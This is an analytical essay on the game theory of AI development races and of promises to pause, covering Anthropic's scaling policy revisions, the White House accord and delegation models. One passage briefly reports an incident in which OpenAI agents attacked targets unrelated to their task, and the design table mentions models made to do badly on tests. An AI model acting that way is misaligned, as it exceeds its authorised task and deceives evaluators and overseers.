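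In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, the leader is more likely to defect. They say that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join an agreement, but with U at 1.5 it would join only if it put q above about 17 percent. The two models differ because they assume different agreements. Aarne and Petrie's agreement preserves a balance of power worth 1 to each side, so a leader that joins gives up its lead. In the other model, a pause lets the leader keep its lead and probably win. Trump's refusal to slow down fits Aarne and Petrie's model, while Chinese suspicion of being kept in second place fits the other.

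### How the fear of catastrophe cancels out

In all of these models, a party that dreads catastrophe more is easier to hold to an agreement. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true once a race is under way. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the thinking that people do. The first to deploy pays a cost I and has a chance p that its system is safe, in which case it wins a prize V. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer damage D. In the simplest case, where the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

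- for the state that deploys first, pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the state that waits, −(1 − p)D

A state goes first if the first payoff is larger than the second. Both payoffs include the expected damage, (1 − p)D, so it cancels and the condition becomes pV > I. The size of the catastrophe, D, therefore doesn't affect the decision.

As an invented example, let p be 0.8, I be 1 and D be 100. A state will race for any prize above 1.25. With a prize of 2, it expects −19.4 from going first and −20 from waiting, so it goes first, although it would much prefer that nobody did. It expects a net benefit from deploying only if the prize is above 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds, here 1.25 and 26.25, the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

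How much a state minds a catastrophe doesn't affect its decision here, but its estimate of how likely one is does, because an unsafe system also fails to win the prize. If p, the estimated chance that the system is safe, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the smallest prize worth racing for doubles to 2.5. This restrains the state much less than fear of ruin would, but evidence of danger could still have some effect.

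### What the rival is expected to do

Tan assumes that if one state does not deploy, its rival will, so the waiting state suffers the damage. Fear of catastrophe cannot restrain anyone unless this assumption changes. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence illustrates why. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the destruction a war would cause counts only against striking, and a more destructive war would give the state a stronger reason to wait.

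Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race in which a shared loss can deter a country from accelerating first but not from following a rival. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both suffer a loss c. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 4, and a country developing normally has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Whatever its rival does, a country raises its chance of coming first by 20 percentage points if it accelerates, which is worth 1.2. If the rival is developing normally, accelerating also causes the loss c, so a c above 1.2 is enough to deter it. If the rival is already accelerating, the country suffers c either way, so it gains 1.2 by accelerating too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General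 Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

A real government would be somewhere between these cases, unsure what its rival will do. If it thinks there is a chance r that the rival will deploy anyway, waiting exposes it to only that share of the expected damage. It should then deploy if pV − I is greater than (1 − r)(1 − p)D. With the same numbers as before, the smallest prize worth racing for becomes:

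| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Damage of 100 | Damage of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| 0% | 26.25 | 251.25 |

Exact cancellation happens only in the first row. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back makes a tenfold increase in damage matter a great deal. The cancellation argument is therefore correct only for a state that is certain its rival will deploy. An agreement could also collapse quickly, because a cautious member that becomes convinced the other has broken out will have lost its main reason to hold back.

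Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no government is ever in that situation. They argued in 2025 that no race had begun, since governments were investing little and researchers still moved freely between countries. Trump's insistence on keeping the American lead makes that claim harder to defend in 2026, although his government is also talking to China about AI risks.

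Before they consider deterrence or new forms of cooperation, their payoffs favor racing more clearly than they suggest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the value of racing twice, first to reflect its dangers and then because a decisive lead is hard to get. A party then gets 3 if both hold back and also 3 if it races alone. If the other party races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but with these numbers it is never worse and sometimes better, so a party with the slightest suspicion that its rival will race should still race. If the payoff for racing alone were slightly lower, holding back would be better for a party confident enough that its rival would hold back too. Their own point that human extinction may be much worse than defeat is a good reason to lower it.

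The fear of losing also depends on what a party expects its rival to do. A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman includes a measure called "enmity", which compares a rival's victory with a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. In the three-member example, where the rival is complying, more enmity helps the agreement. If losing is worth 0 instead of 0.5, the 5 percent member complies up to a w of 0.70 instead of 0.55, because it is more afraid of starting a race it might lose.

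Now suppose the rival is already racing. If the party holds back, there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and, if catastrophe is avoided, a 20 percent chance that the party wins. Racing raises that chance of winning to 50 percent. If losing is worth 0.5, the party will race as long as the total chance of catastrophe stays below 37 percent. If losing is worth 0, the limit rises to 64 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they fit the warning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

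Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs even when a rival is determined to race. A penalty that only the first to deploy pays deters racing because it does not cancel out. Sharing the prize reduces the gain from being first, and with an equal split nobody has a reason to hurry. Tan admits that removing the problem completely would take a penalty of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which is more than anyone could pay.

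The damage also fails to cancel when a state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, and in this case the difference favours racing. If the state puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, going first lowers the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.2. With D at 100, that reduction is worth 10, so the state would race even if winning brought no other benefit. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI justify building what they warn about. The premium grows with D, so a state that fears catastrophe and distrusts its rival's safety work may be the first to abandon restraint.

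## Why promises to hold back are revised later

The models above treat defection as a single decision in which each party knows the stakes. But a promise to limit training has to last through many decisions, and the party making it does not know how close its rivals will be when those decisions come. Economists have studied a version of this problem in which the promise fails even though that party has learned nothing new and its goals have not changed.

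### The flood plain

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) describe a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere and no defences would be needed. But they can work out that once the houses are built, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build on the plain, and the government pays for levees.

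This is *time inconsistency*, in which a plan that is best when announced is no longer best for its maker when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government takes the whole future into account at every step, so short-sightedness is not the cause. But by the time it decides about the levees, people have already chosen where to live, and keeping its word can no longer influence them. People who have watched this happen learn to discount such announcements, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*.

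The mathematics shows exactly what the government stops considering. Let it choose a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, let the public make decisions x₁ now and x₂ later, and let S measure how well everything turns out. The public's decision now depends partly on the policy it expects later. When the later date arrives, the government chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself in advance would choose π₂ so that

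(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is how much the expected later policy changes what the public does now. In the example, it is how much the expectation of levees changes how many houses people build. Once the houses exist, the government takes them as given and the term disappears. If nobody's earlier behaviour depends on the later policy, the term is zero and there is no time inconsistency.

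Patents raise the same difficulty. Once somebody has invented a useful machine, letting everyone copy it would be efficient, but fewer people would invent things if they expected that. Governments deal with this by fixing the length of a patent in law, and a law against building on the flood plain would work too. States that promise each other to limit AI training have no higher law to bind them, although they could hand some decisions to a body with less to gain from breaking the promise.

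### A pause promised in advance

A developer that promises to pause when its models reach a dangerous ability is in much the same position as the government, and its rivals are in the position of the people choosing where to live.

Suppose one developer promises a six-month pause at such a trigger. If its rival believes the promise, the rival feels less pressure and works more carefully for the next two years, which is worth 5 to the first developer (the numbers here are invented). When the trigger comes, the first developer loses nothing by pausing if the rival is far behind and 3 if the rival is close, after allowing for the gain in safety. A promise that it always keeps is therefore worth at least 2. But by the time the trigger comes, the developer has already gained the 5, and if the rival is close, it can avoid losing 3 by continuing to train. The rival can work this out beforehand,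 so it never slows down, and the first developer never gets the 5. The first developer would therefore be better off if it were unable to break its promise.

The developer also expects to lose less by holding back when it makes the promise than it may when the trigger comes. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a rival will be close at that point, the expected loss is 0.6. If a rival is in fact close, the loss is 3. A developer can therefore make the promise in good faith, with a correct estimate of the expected loss, and later not want to keep it.

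A greater fear of catastrophe doesn't reliably stop developers from revising their promises to hold back because, as in Tan's model, it does little to restrain a developer that is sure its rival will go ahead anyway.

### Evidence, incentives and new decision-makers

Revising a limit counts as time inconsistency only when a party does it because its incentives have changed. A party may also revise a limit because it has learned something about the risk or because someone else now makes the decision.

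Anthropic changed its safety policy in October 2024, citing new evidence. Its first policy had treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company later concluded that this ability did not require them at the level it had originally chosen, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. Evidence can also make a party more cautious. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, which he attributes to the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI and to the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task.

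Promises can also be revised because the decision-maker changes. An election can bring in a president who accepts more risk, or a company may appoint a chief executive who does too. The new leader might never have wanted the limit, so the fact that it served the predecessor's interest does not help keep it in place.

One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what the promiser would have wanted when it made the promise. It would have wanted to stay free to respond to new evidence, but not to give in to a temptation it could already foresee, and it might have given something up to rule that out. However, outsiders usually see only the revised text and the stated reason, and a developer that wants to continue training has an interest in finding evidence that its old trigger was too strict. Telling the causes apart will be especially hard for regime members whose risk estimates differ, because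 one member's honest reassessment may look like an excuse to another.

### Trusting the leader not to use its lead

James Fearon in 1995 and Robert Powell in 2006 analysed a related problem that can lead to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each expects 40 from war, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40. Now suppose one state is about to gain a large lead in AI, which would cut the other's chance of winning to one in ten. The other state could then expect nothing from fighting, and the rising state would not need to concede anything. The rising state may promise now to give the other 45, but the other knows that the rising state will have no reason to keep that promise once it is ahead. The other state therefore fights today for an expected 40,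 although both would have preferred the split.

The promise fails because the leader's later strength removes its reason to keep it, not because either state has misunderstood the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell for the point that a shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict even when both sides know everything relevant.

A state that is behind in AI can refuse to sign a training limit or race in secret, both of which are less drastic than war. If it joins a pacing agreement that keeps the current ranking, it has to trust that the leader will not later use the lead against it. Amodei's aim of pacing without sacrificing the American lead therefore gives Beijing a reason to refuse.

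Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do about such fears. In their worst case, the United States gains a *decisive strategic advantage* and uses it to threaten another country's survival. A country with this advantage can get its way through every kind of power and stay in that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may well be impossible, but a rival that believed it was possible could still attack to prevent it.

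A public promise is the obvious remedy. It works by "tying hands", which means exposing the promiser to a penalty if it later breaks its word. The penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain from its advantage. Otherwise, such a government could make the same promise and break it once it was strong enough. Patell and Guest doubt that embarrassment would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments normally punish such behaviour in later dealings, but a country with overwhelming power would need those dealings less. Patell and Guest add that a government's aims can change with its staff or its growing power, so even accurate information about what it wants today gives only limited reassurance.

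This is why they also consider what they call *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten others in this way. The options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of how a model should behave, using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain abilities, and changing who in government may use those systems. They expect that full credibility, if achievable at all, would take both large policy changes and technical breakthroughs.

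Partial reassurance may be enough in practice. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to threaten the rival's survival. The combined chance is 10 percent. If the rival would attack only above 8 percent, restraint measures that lowered the last figure to 30 percent would be enough, because the combined chance would fall to 7.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

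Most of the proposed measures concern what the government does with powerful AI, but companies build it, and a company's lead can still frighten a foreign government. Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If China saw Anthropic or OpenAI the same way, a company's promise to behave well would do little to reassure it without a matching promise from the US government.

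### What became of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, is a good test because the company made its promise when the conditions that would trigger it were still distant. The policy required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, as models' abilities became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the requirement that the company "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safeguards. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the testing rules more flexible but kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

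The promise had some effect. Anthropic says that, to comply, it developed better filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the third level of safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. The same month, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not much affect the risks the standard addressed. That may be correct, but the company also had an obvious interest in an easier standard just as it had to meet it.

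The next important threshold concerned AI that could do AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. On 24 February, version 3.0 removed the unconditional commitment to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was ambiguous evidence. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. Stronger models become available before longer laboratory studies end. This ambiguity is a good reason to doubt the old thresholds, but not to think that the models are safer than expected, and Anthropic says that it applied the stricter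 safeguards in unclear cases anyway. It complained that its own uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Politics was another reason for the revision. Anthropic had hoped that governments would take over as the dangers became clearer, but it found that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. This was partly because the decision-makers in Washington had changed, though those at Anthropic had not.

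The company also said that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which described the strongest level of security as "currently not possible". A company bound by the old pledge to pause might therefore have had to stop training for years while its rivals continued. Anthropic says that when it made the pledge in 2023, it already recognised that some later safeguards would probably be beyond any one company, and hoped to be coordinating with governments by the time they were needed.

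Time inconsistency explains the timing of the revision better than new evidence does, with one qualification. The government in the flood-plain example keeps its promise on paper until people have built their houses, whereas Anthropic changed its promise before it was put to the test. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that a situation in which one developer pauses and the others do not "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, the company replaced a promise it would not have wanted to keep with one it would. That is more honest than waiting to break the old promise, but it gives up whatever restraint that promise might have encouraged in other developers. This effect had so far been modest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, but Anthropic admits that its thresholds did not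 produce much agreement about the risks.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had led people to expect. It had always called the policy a living document, and its current rules let it publish a revision on the day the revision takes effect. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", giving up the freedom to change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied that employees had told him the policy was binding in this way more than a dozen times and had urged him to hold the company to it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them now regard any developer's safety commitments as worthless. People who relied on Anthropic's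 assurances have good reason to give its next one less weight, though dismissing every developer's commitments goes too far.

Anthropic replaced the pledge partly with a list of targets that it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One target, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal system that could attack the company's own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The company reports finishing in October 2026, almost three months early. Such promises are easier to keep because a close rival gives the company no reason to abandon them, but they do not limit what it may train.

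### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay development in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix to the policy. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
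|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own reduction of risk is at least as good as theirs |
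| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A company loses relatively little by waiting in these circumstances. If it has a large lead, it can lose some time and still be ahead. If its rivals are all careful, it has less reason to fear what they will do while it catches up on safety. None of the promises requires a pause when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

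The conditions are also hard to check, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of them applies. It decides for itself whether its models count as highly capable, and it revised that definition in July 2026. The threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other causes slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this is from the doubling in the definition.

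By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework starts with a requirement and then allows an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

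Such exceptions can reinforce each other. If a risk-tolerant developer released a dangerous model, OpenAI could relax its safeguards in response. Anthropic could then no longer say that every competitor had strong safety measures, so one of its promises to delay would no longer apply. Neither company would have broken a promise, but both would be less constrained.

The developers' broadest joint promise makes no exception for what rivals do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, but xAI had only a draft, which it did not finish until August.

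Publication dates are easier to check than whether a company would honour its promise to stop. Each company sets its own thresholds, and none of the frameworks described earlier specifies what probability would be too high. Anthropic's statement that it cannot unilaterally follow its industry-wide recommendations is also hard to reconcile with the spirit of its Seoul promise, though the recommendations and the Seoul thresholds may not be the same.

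### From an open letter to a six-week delay

In their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier companies asked the US government to act but did not commit their employers to anything.

In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever anyone else did. He asked for limits on speed to come through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries, with government support where the law required it, and then through attempts to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In its revised safety policy, the company likewise promises unconditionally to be more open but makes most of its restraint depend on others. Since laws take time, Amodei also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

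Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes replies from two of Amodei's rivals. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised evaluators with similar access, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but neither promised to train more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leader's offer to slow down is suspicious because it has more to gain from an agreement that preserves the order of the companies, but it is also practical because its lead lets it slow down first.

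On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
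- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies promised to do all this whether or not the law required it, so the accord does not depend on what rivals do. But it leaves most of the difficult choices to the companies themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single method of testing. The companies will develop shared standards in later meetings. The four layers also do not limit the speed or size of training, which helps explain how Zuckerberg, who had resisted a slowdown, could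 sign alongside Amodei and call the accord a significant positive step.

Such an accord may last because keeping it would not slow its signatories down much, so they have no strong reason to abandon it when a rival gets close. The text mentions that turning the steps into law may make sense, and a legal duty to accept outside audits would be harder to drop than a voluntary commitment.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, postponing the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Accounts differ on how much Anthropic has paused. Nolan mainly describes delayed training, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve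 safety* also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while the gap between American and Chinese models is usually six to twelve months. If Anthropic leads by three months, it is risking about half of its lead. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, from building models to safety work. The reassignment is harder to fake than an announcement and would take some time to reverse.

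Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had said in April that it could pause even when its policy did not require it, and it did so within a year of dropping its absolute pledge. This suggests that a company may slow down even if it has not bound itself in advance.

But the episode is weak evidence about how a company behaves when restraint hurts its business. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7 percent after the announcement. Protests and a public statement by a coalition of critics that the company was not a safe laboratory also gave it reasons to be seen slowing down. And it announced the delay only when it was ready to begin, so its incentives had little time to change. January will be a better test because the company has said that it may wait longer if the safety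 work is unfinished, and a competitor may have released a stronger model by then.

### Handing the lead to less careful rivals

Anthropic defends its weaker pledge mainly by arguing that a responsible developer can make the world less safe by stopping alone. If the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Amodei adds that a leading company can draw others towards better practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

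This argument is serious, but it applies more to some pauses than to others. A developer whose rivals are three months behind will probably lose the lead if it stops for a year, but may keep it if it stops for six weeks. Anthropic accepts this by promising to delay while it has a significant lead. Amodei also concedes that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly. Losing the lead is therefore less harmful than the argument implies if the new leader is nearly as careful.

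Every developer can also use the same defence. Each can sincerely believe that its own work is the safest, and if all of them act on that belief, none stops. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would discover this or why it would then act on it. A promise that depends on the promiser's own belief may be sincere, but outsiders can do little to check it.

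Conditional pledges solve part of the problem. Suppose one side in the assurance game described earlier promises to pace no matter what. If the other side races, the first side gets 0 by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it, so the other side has no reason to believe the promise would hold. If the first side instead promises to pace as long as the other does, it will want to keep its promise. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even the conditional promise isn't credible, because each side would gain by breaking it once the other had slowed down.

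A conditional pledge covers fewer situations than an absolute one, which makes it weaker but often more believable. Two such pledges may still produce no restraint. If each party promises to slow down when the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. One of them has to slow down first, and each has to be able to see what the other is doing. A short voluntary delay by a leader can help even if it barely lowers the risk by itself, because it gives rivals something to match and requires little sacrifice.

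Promises to hold back are harder to keep when developers tolerate different levels of risk. Anthropic's pledge depends on whether competitors can make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, and the company acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good safety work is. A cautious developer may conclude in good faith that a risk-tolerant rival's safeguards are inadequate, and that its own promise to delay therefore does not apply. This becomes more likely the stricter its standard for rivals is. To avoid this, the parties would have to agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough, but a member that tolerates more risk will usually ask for less evidence.

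## Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

Parties that agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough can write that into the agreement as a rule. Alternatively, they can give someone *discretion*, the authority to decide case by case. Anyone can check whether a member kept to a fixed limit, but the limit's drafters cannot foresee how the technology will change. Someone with discretion can follow the evidence, but everyone who dislikes the likely decision has a reason to pressure them. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly for central banks and government budgets, and two of their results are useful for AI.

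### A delegate more cautious than the government

A government that wants more employment is tempted to let inflation rise. People expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. This is another case of time inconsistency. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) shows that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People then expect less inflation, so there is less of it. But when a large shock hits the economy, such as a jump in oil prices, this banker does too little to protect jobs. The ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on controlling inflation.

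A textbook version of the model shows how the two effects trade off. Let w be the weight the banker puts on inflation, with a weight of 1 on employment, and let σ² be the variance of the shocks. If society's own weight on inflation is 1 and it wants employment to be one unit above its normal level, its expected loss is

1/w² + σ²(1 + w²)/(1 + w)²,

plus a constant that is the same for every banker. The first term is the cost of the inflation that people expect, which a stricter banker reduces. The second is the cost of the shocks, which rises if the banker is too strict.

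| Banker's weight on inflation | Loss with small shocks (σ² = 1) | Loss with large shocks (σ² = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 2.61 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Appointing a central banker who is somewhat stricter on inflation than society is helps whether shocks are small or large. A banker who cares only about inflation is still better than one who shares society's preferences when shocks are small, but is the worst choice when shocks are large.

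In a training regime, the delegate might be the head of an agency that approves large training runs, someone who cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than the governments that appointed them. Rivals would find the limit easier to believe because they would expect this person to hold to it. But the delegate would be too slow to relax the limit if researchers found a much safer training method, or if a pandemic made a stronger model urgently useful. AI produces many such surprises, which is a reason not to simply choose the most worried candidate. However, the formula assumes that being too strict and being too lax are equally easy to recover from. A catastrophe might be permanent, so the ideal delegate for AI is probably stricter than the table suggests.

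Delegation only works if the government cannot dismiss or overrule the delegate as soon as a decision is inconvenient. Laws protect many central bankers from this, yet the economist Carola Binder found in 2018 that about a tenth of central banks face political pressure on average, and that inflation is higher where they do. A body that answered to several great powers would lack that legal protection.

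Rogoff also assumes a single society with a single set of preferences. In the earlier example, a delegate who accepts a 1 percent risk would be more cautious than states B and C, which accept 2 percent, but less cautious than A, which accepts 0.5 percent. By handing over the decision, A would accept more risk than it would choose. It might still agree, because otherwise B would decide for itself.

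### Freedom up to a cap

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study how much choice to leave to someone who knows more than you do but wants too much of something. Their main case is a person tempted to spend instead of saving, and they extend it to citizens who write a budget rule for their government. The citizens value public spending g and private consumption c at θU(g) + W(c), where θ is how useful public services are this year. Only the government knows θ, but it values public spending more than the citizens do and maximises θU(g)/β + W(c), with β below 1. The citizens can only decide which budgets to allow. They always do best by limiting spending, and for many distributions of θ a simple cap is enough.

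The same reasoning applies to a developer. Suppose the ideal size for its next training run, taking everyone's interests into account, is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 units of computing. Only the developer knows the ideal size, and it always wants to exceed it by a fixed percentage. The best cap equals the average ideal size in the cases where the cap limits the developer. These numbers are invented, but the method for finding the cap comes from the paper.

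| How far the developer wants to exceed the right size | Best cap | How often it can choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | Half the time |
| 67% | 1.07 | One time in seven |
| 100% | 1.00 | Never |

A request for more than 1.5 units could never be justified, so forbidding it does no harm. In the first row, the best cap is lower, at 1.25 units, because the developer exaggerates. If it asks for 1.4 units, the right size is 1.12, and the cap brings the run closer to that size. Below the cap, the benefit of using the developer's knowledge outweighs the harm from its bias. In the last row, the developer's bias is so large that the regime does better by fixing the size of every run.

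Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar answer for central banks. They recommend a cap on inflation, and they would give the bank less freedom under it when the temptation to inflate is stronger or the bank's private information matters less. A cap alone is not always best, though. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, correct two of the original paper's results and show that the best arrangement can include a penalty that hurts both sides, even for the party with the greatest need.

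Some of the assumptions fit AI training well. Developers under competitive pressure want to train more than a regulator would like, so the direction of their bias is known. They also know more about their models than any regulator does. But they often cannot predict what the next model will be able to do. This makes their private information less valuable, which favours a tighter rule.

Three other assumptions fit less well. First, the basic result requires an upper bound on how useful more spending, or here more training, could be. Amador and colleagues note that without this bound, a large enough chance of extreme values can make full freedom optimal. Someone who thinks a single training run could bring almost unlimited benefits might use this to argue against any cap, although the same uncertainty applies to the possible harm.

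The extension to many periods assumes that each year's information is unrelated to the last. In AI, however, a discovery that a training method is dangerous remains relevant for years. *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2018), discussed below, cites Halac and Yared's earlier work on budgets, in which shocks persist. The best rule then depends on past events, so a regime for AI might need a cap that changes with its members' record.

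The assumption that fits an AI training regime worst is that everyone shares a standard for what is right. Athey and colleagues assume an agreed measure of social welfare, and Amador and colleagues likewise assume one set of preferences from which the agent departs. If members tolerate different levels of risk, each would draw the table from its own point of view. A cautious member would put a risk-tolerant one in the bottom row and offer it no discretion, while the risk-tolerant member would place itself in the top row or think it had no bias.

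### Four designs compared

A regime could use a compute threshold, a capability trigger, a safety case that a regulator judges, or an expert body that can halt training. These options are listed roughly from least to most reliant on judgement.

| Design | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Speed | Openness to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Low, and declines as algorithms improve | High if inspectors can see the chips | Applies at once, but slow to amend | Developers can split runs or train more efficiently |
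| Capability trigger | As good as the tests | Moderate | Applies only once a model has the ability | Developers can choose weak tests or make models do badly |
| Safety case judged by a regulator | Potentially high, but the science is immature | Low, because outsiders must judge an argument | Slow | The developer selects the evidence |
| Expert body with power to halt | Depends on its information and skill | Low, because outsiders see a decision without knowing whether it was right | Potentially very fast | Members can lobby it or choose sympathetic experts |

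No design is best on every criterion. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so weak evidence leads to a refusal. With an expert body, the burden may fall on whoever wants to stop a training run, in which case the run continues if the evidence is weak. Who bears the burden may matter more to a cautious member than how good the experts are.

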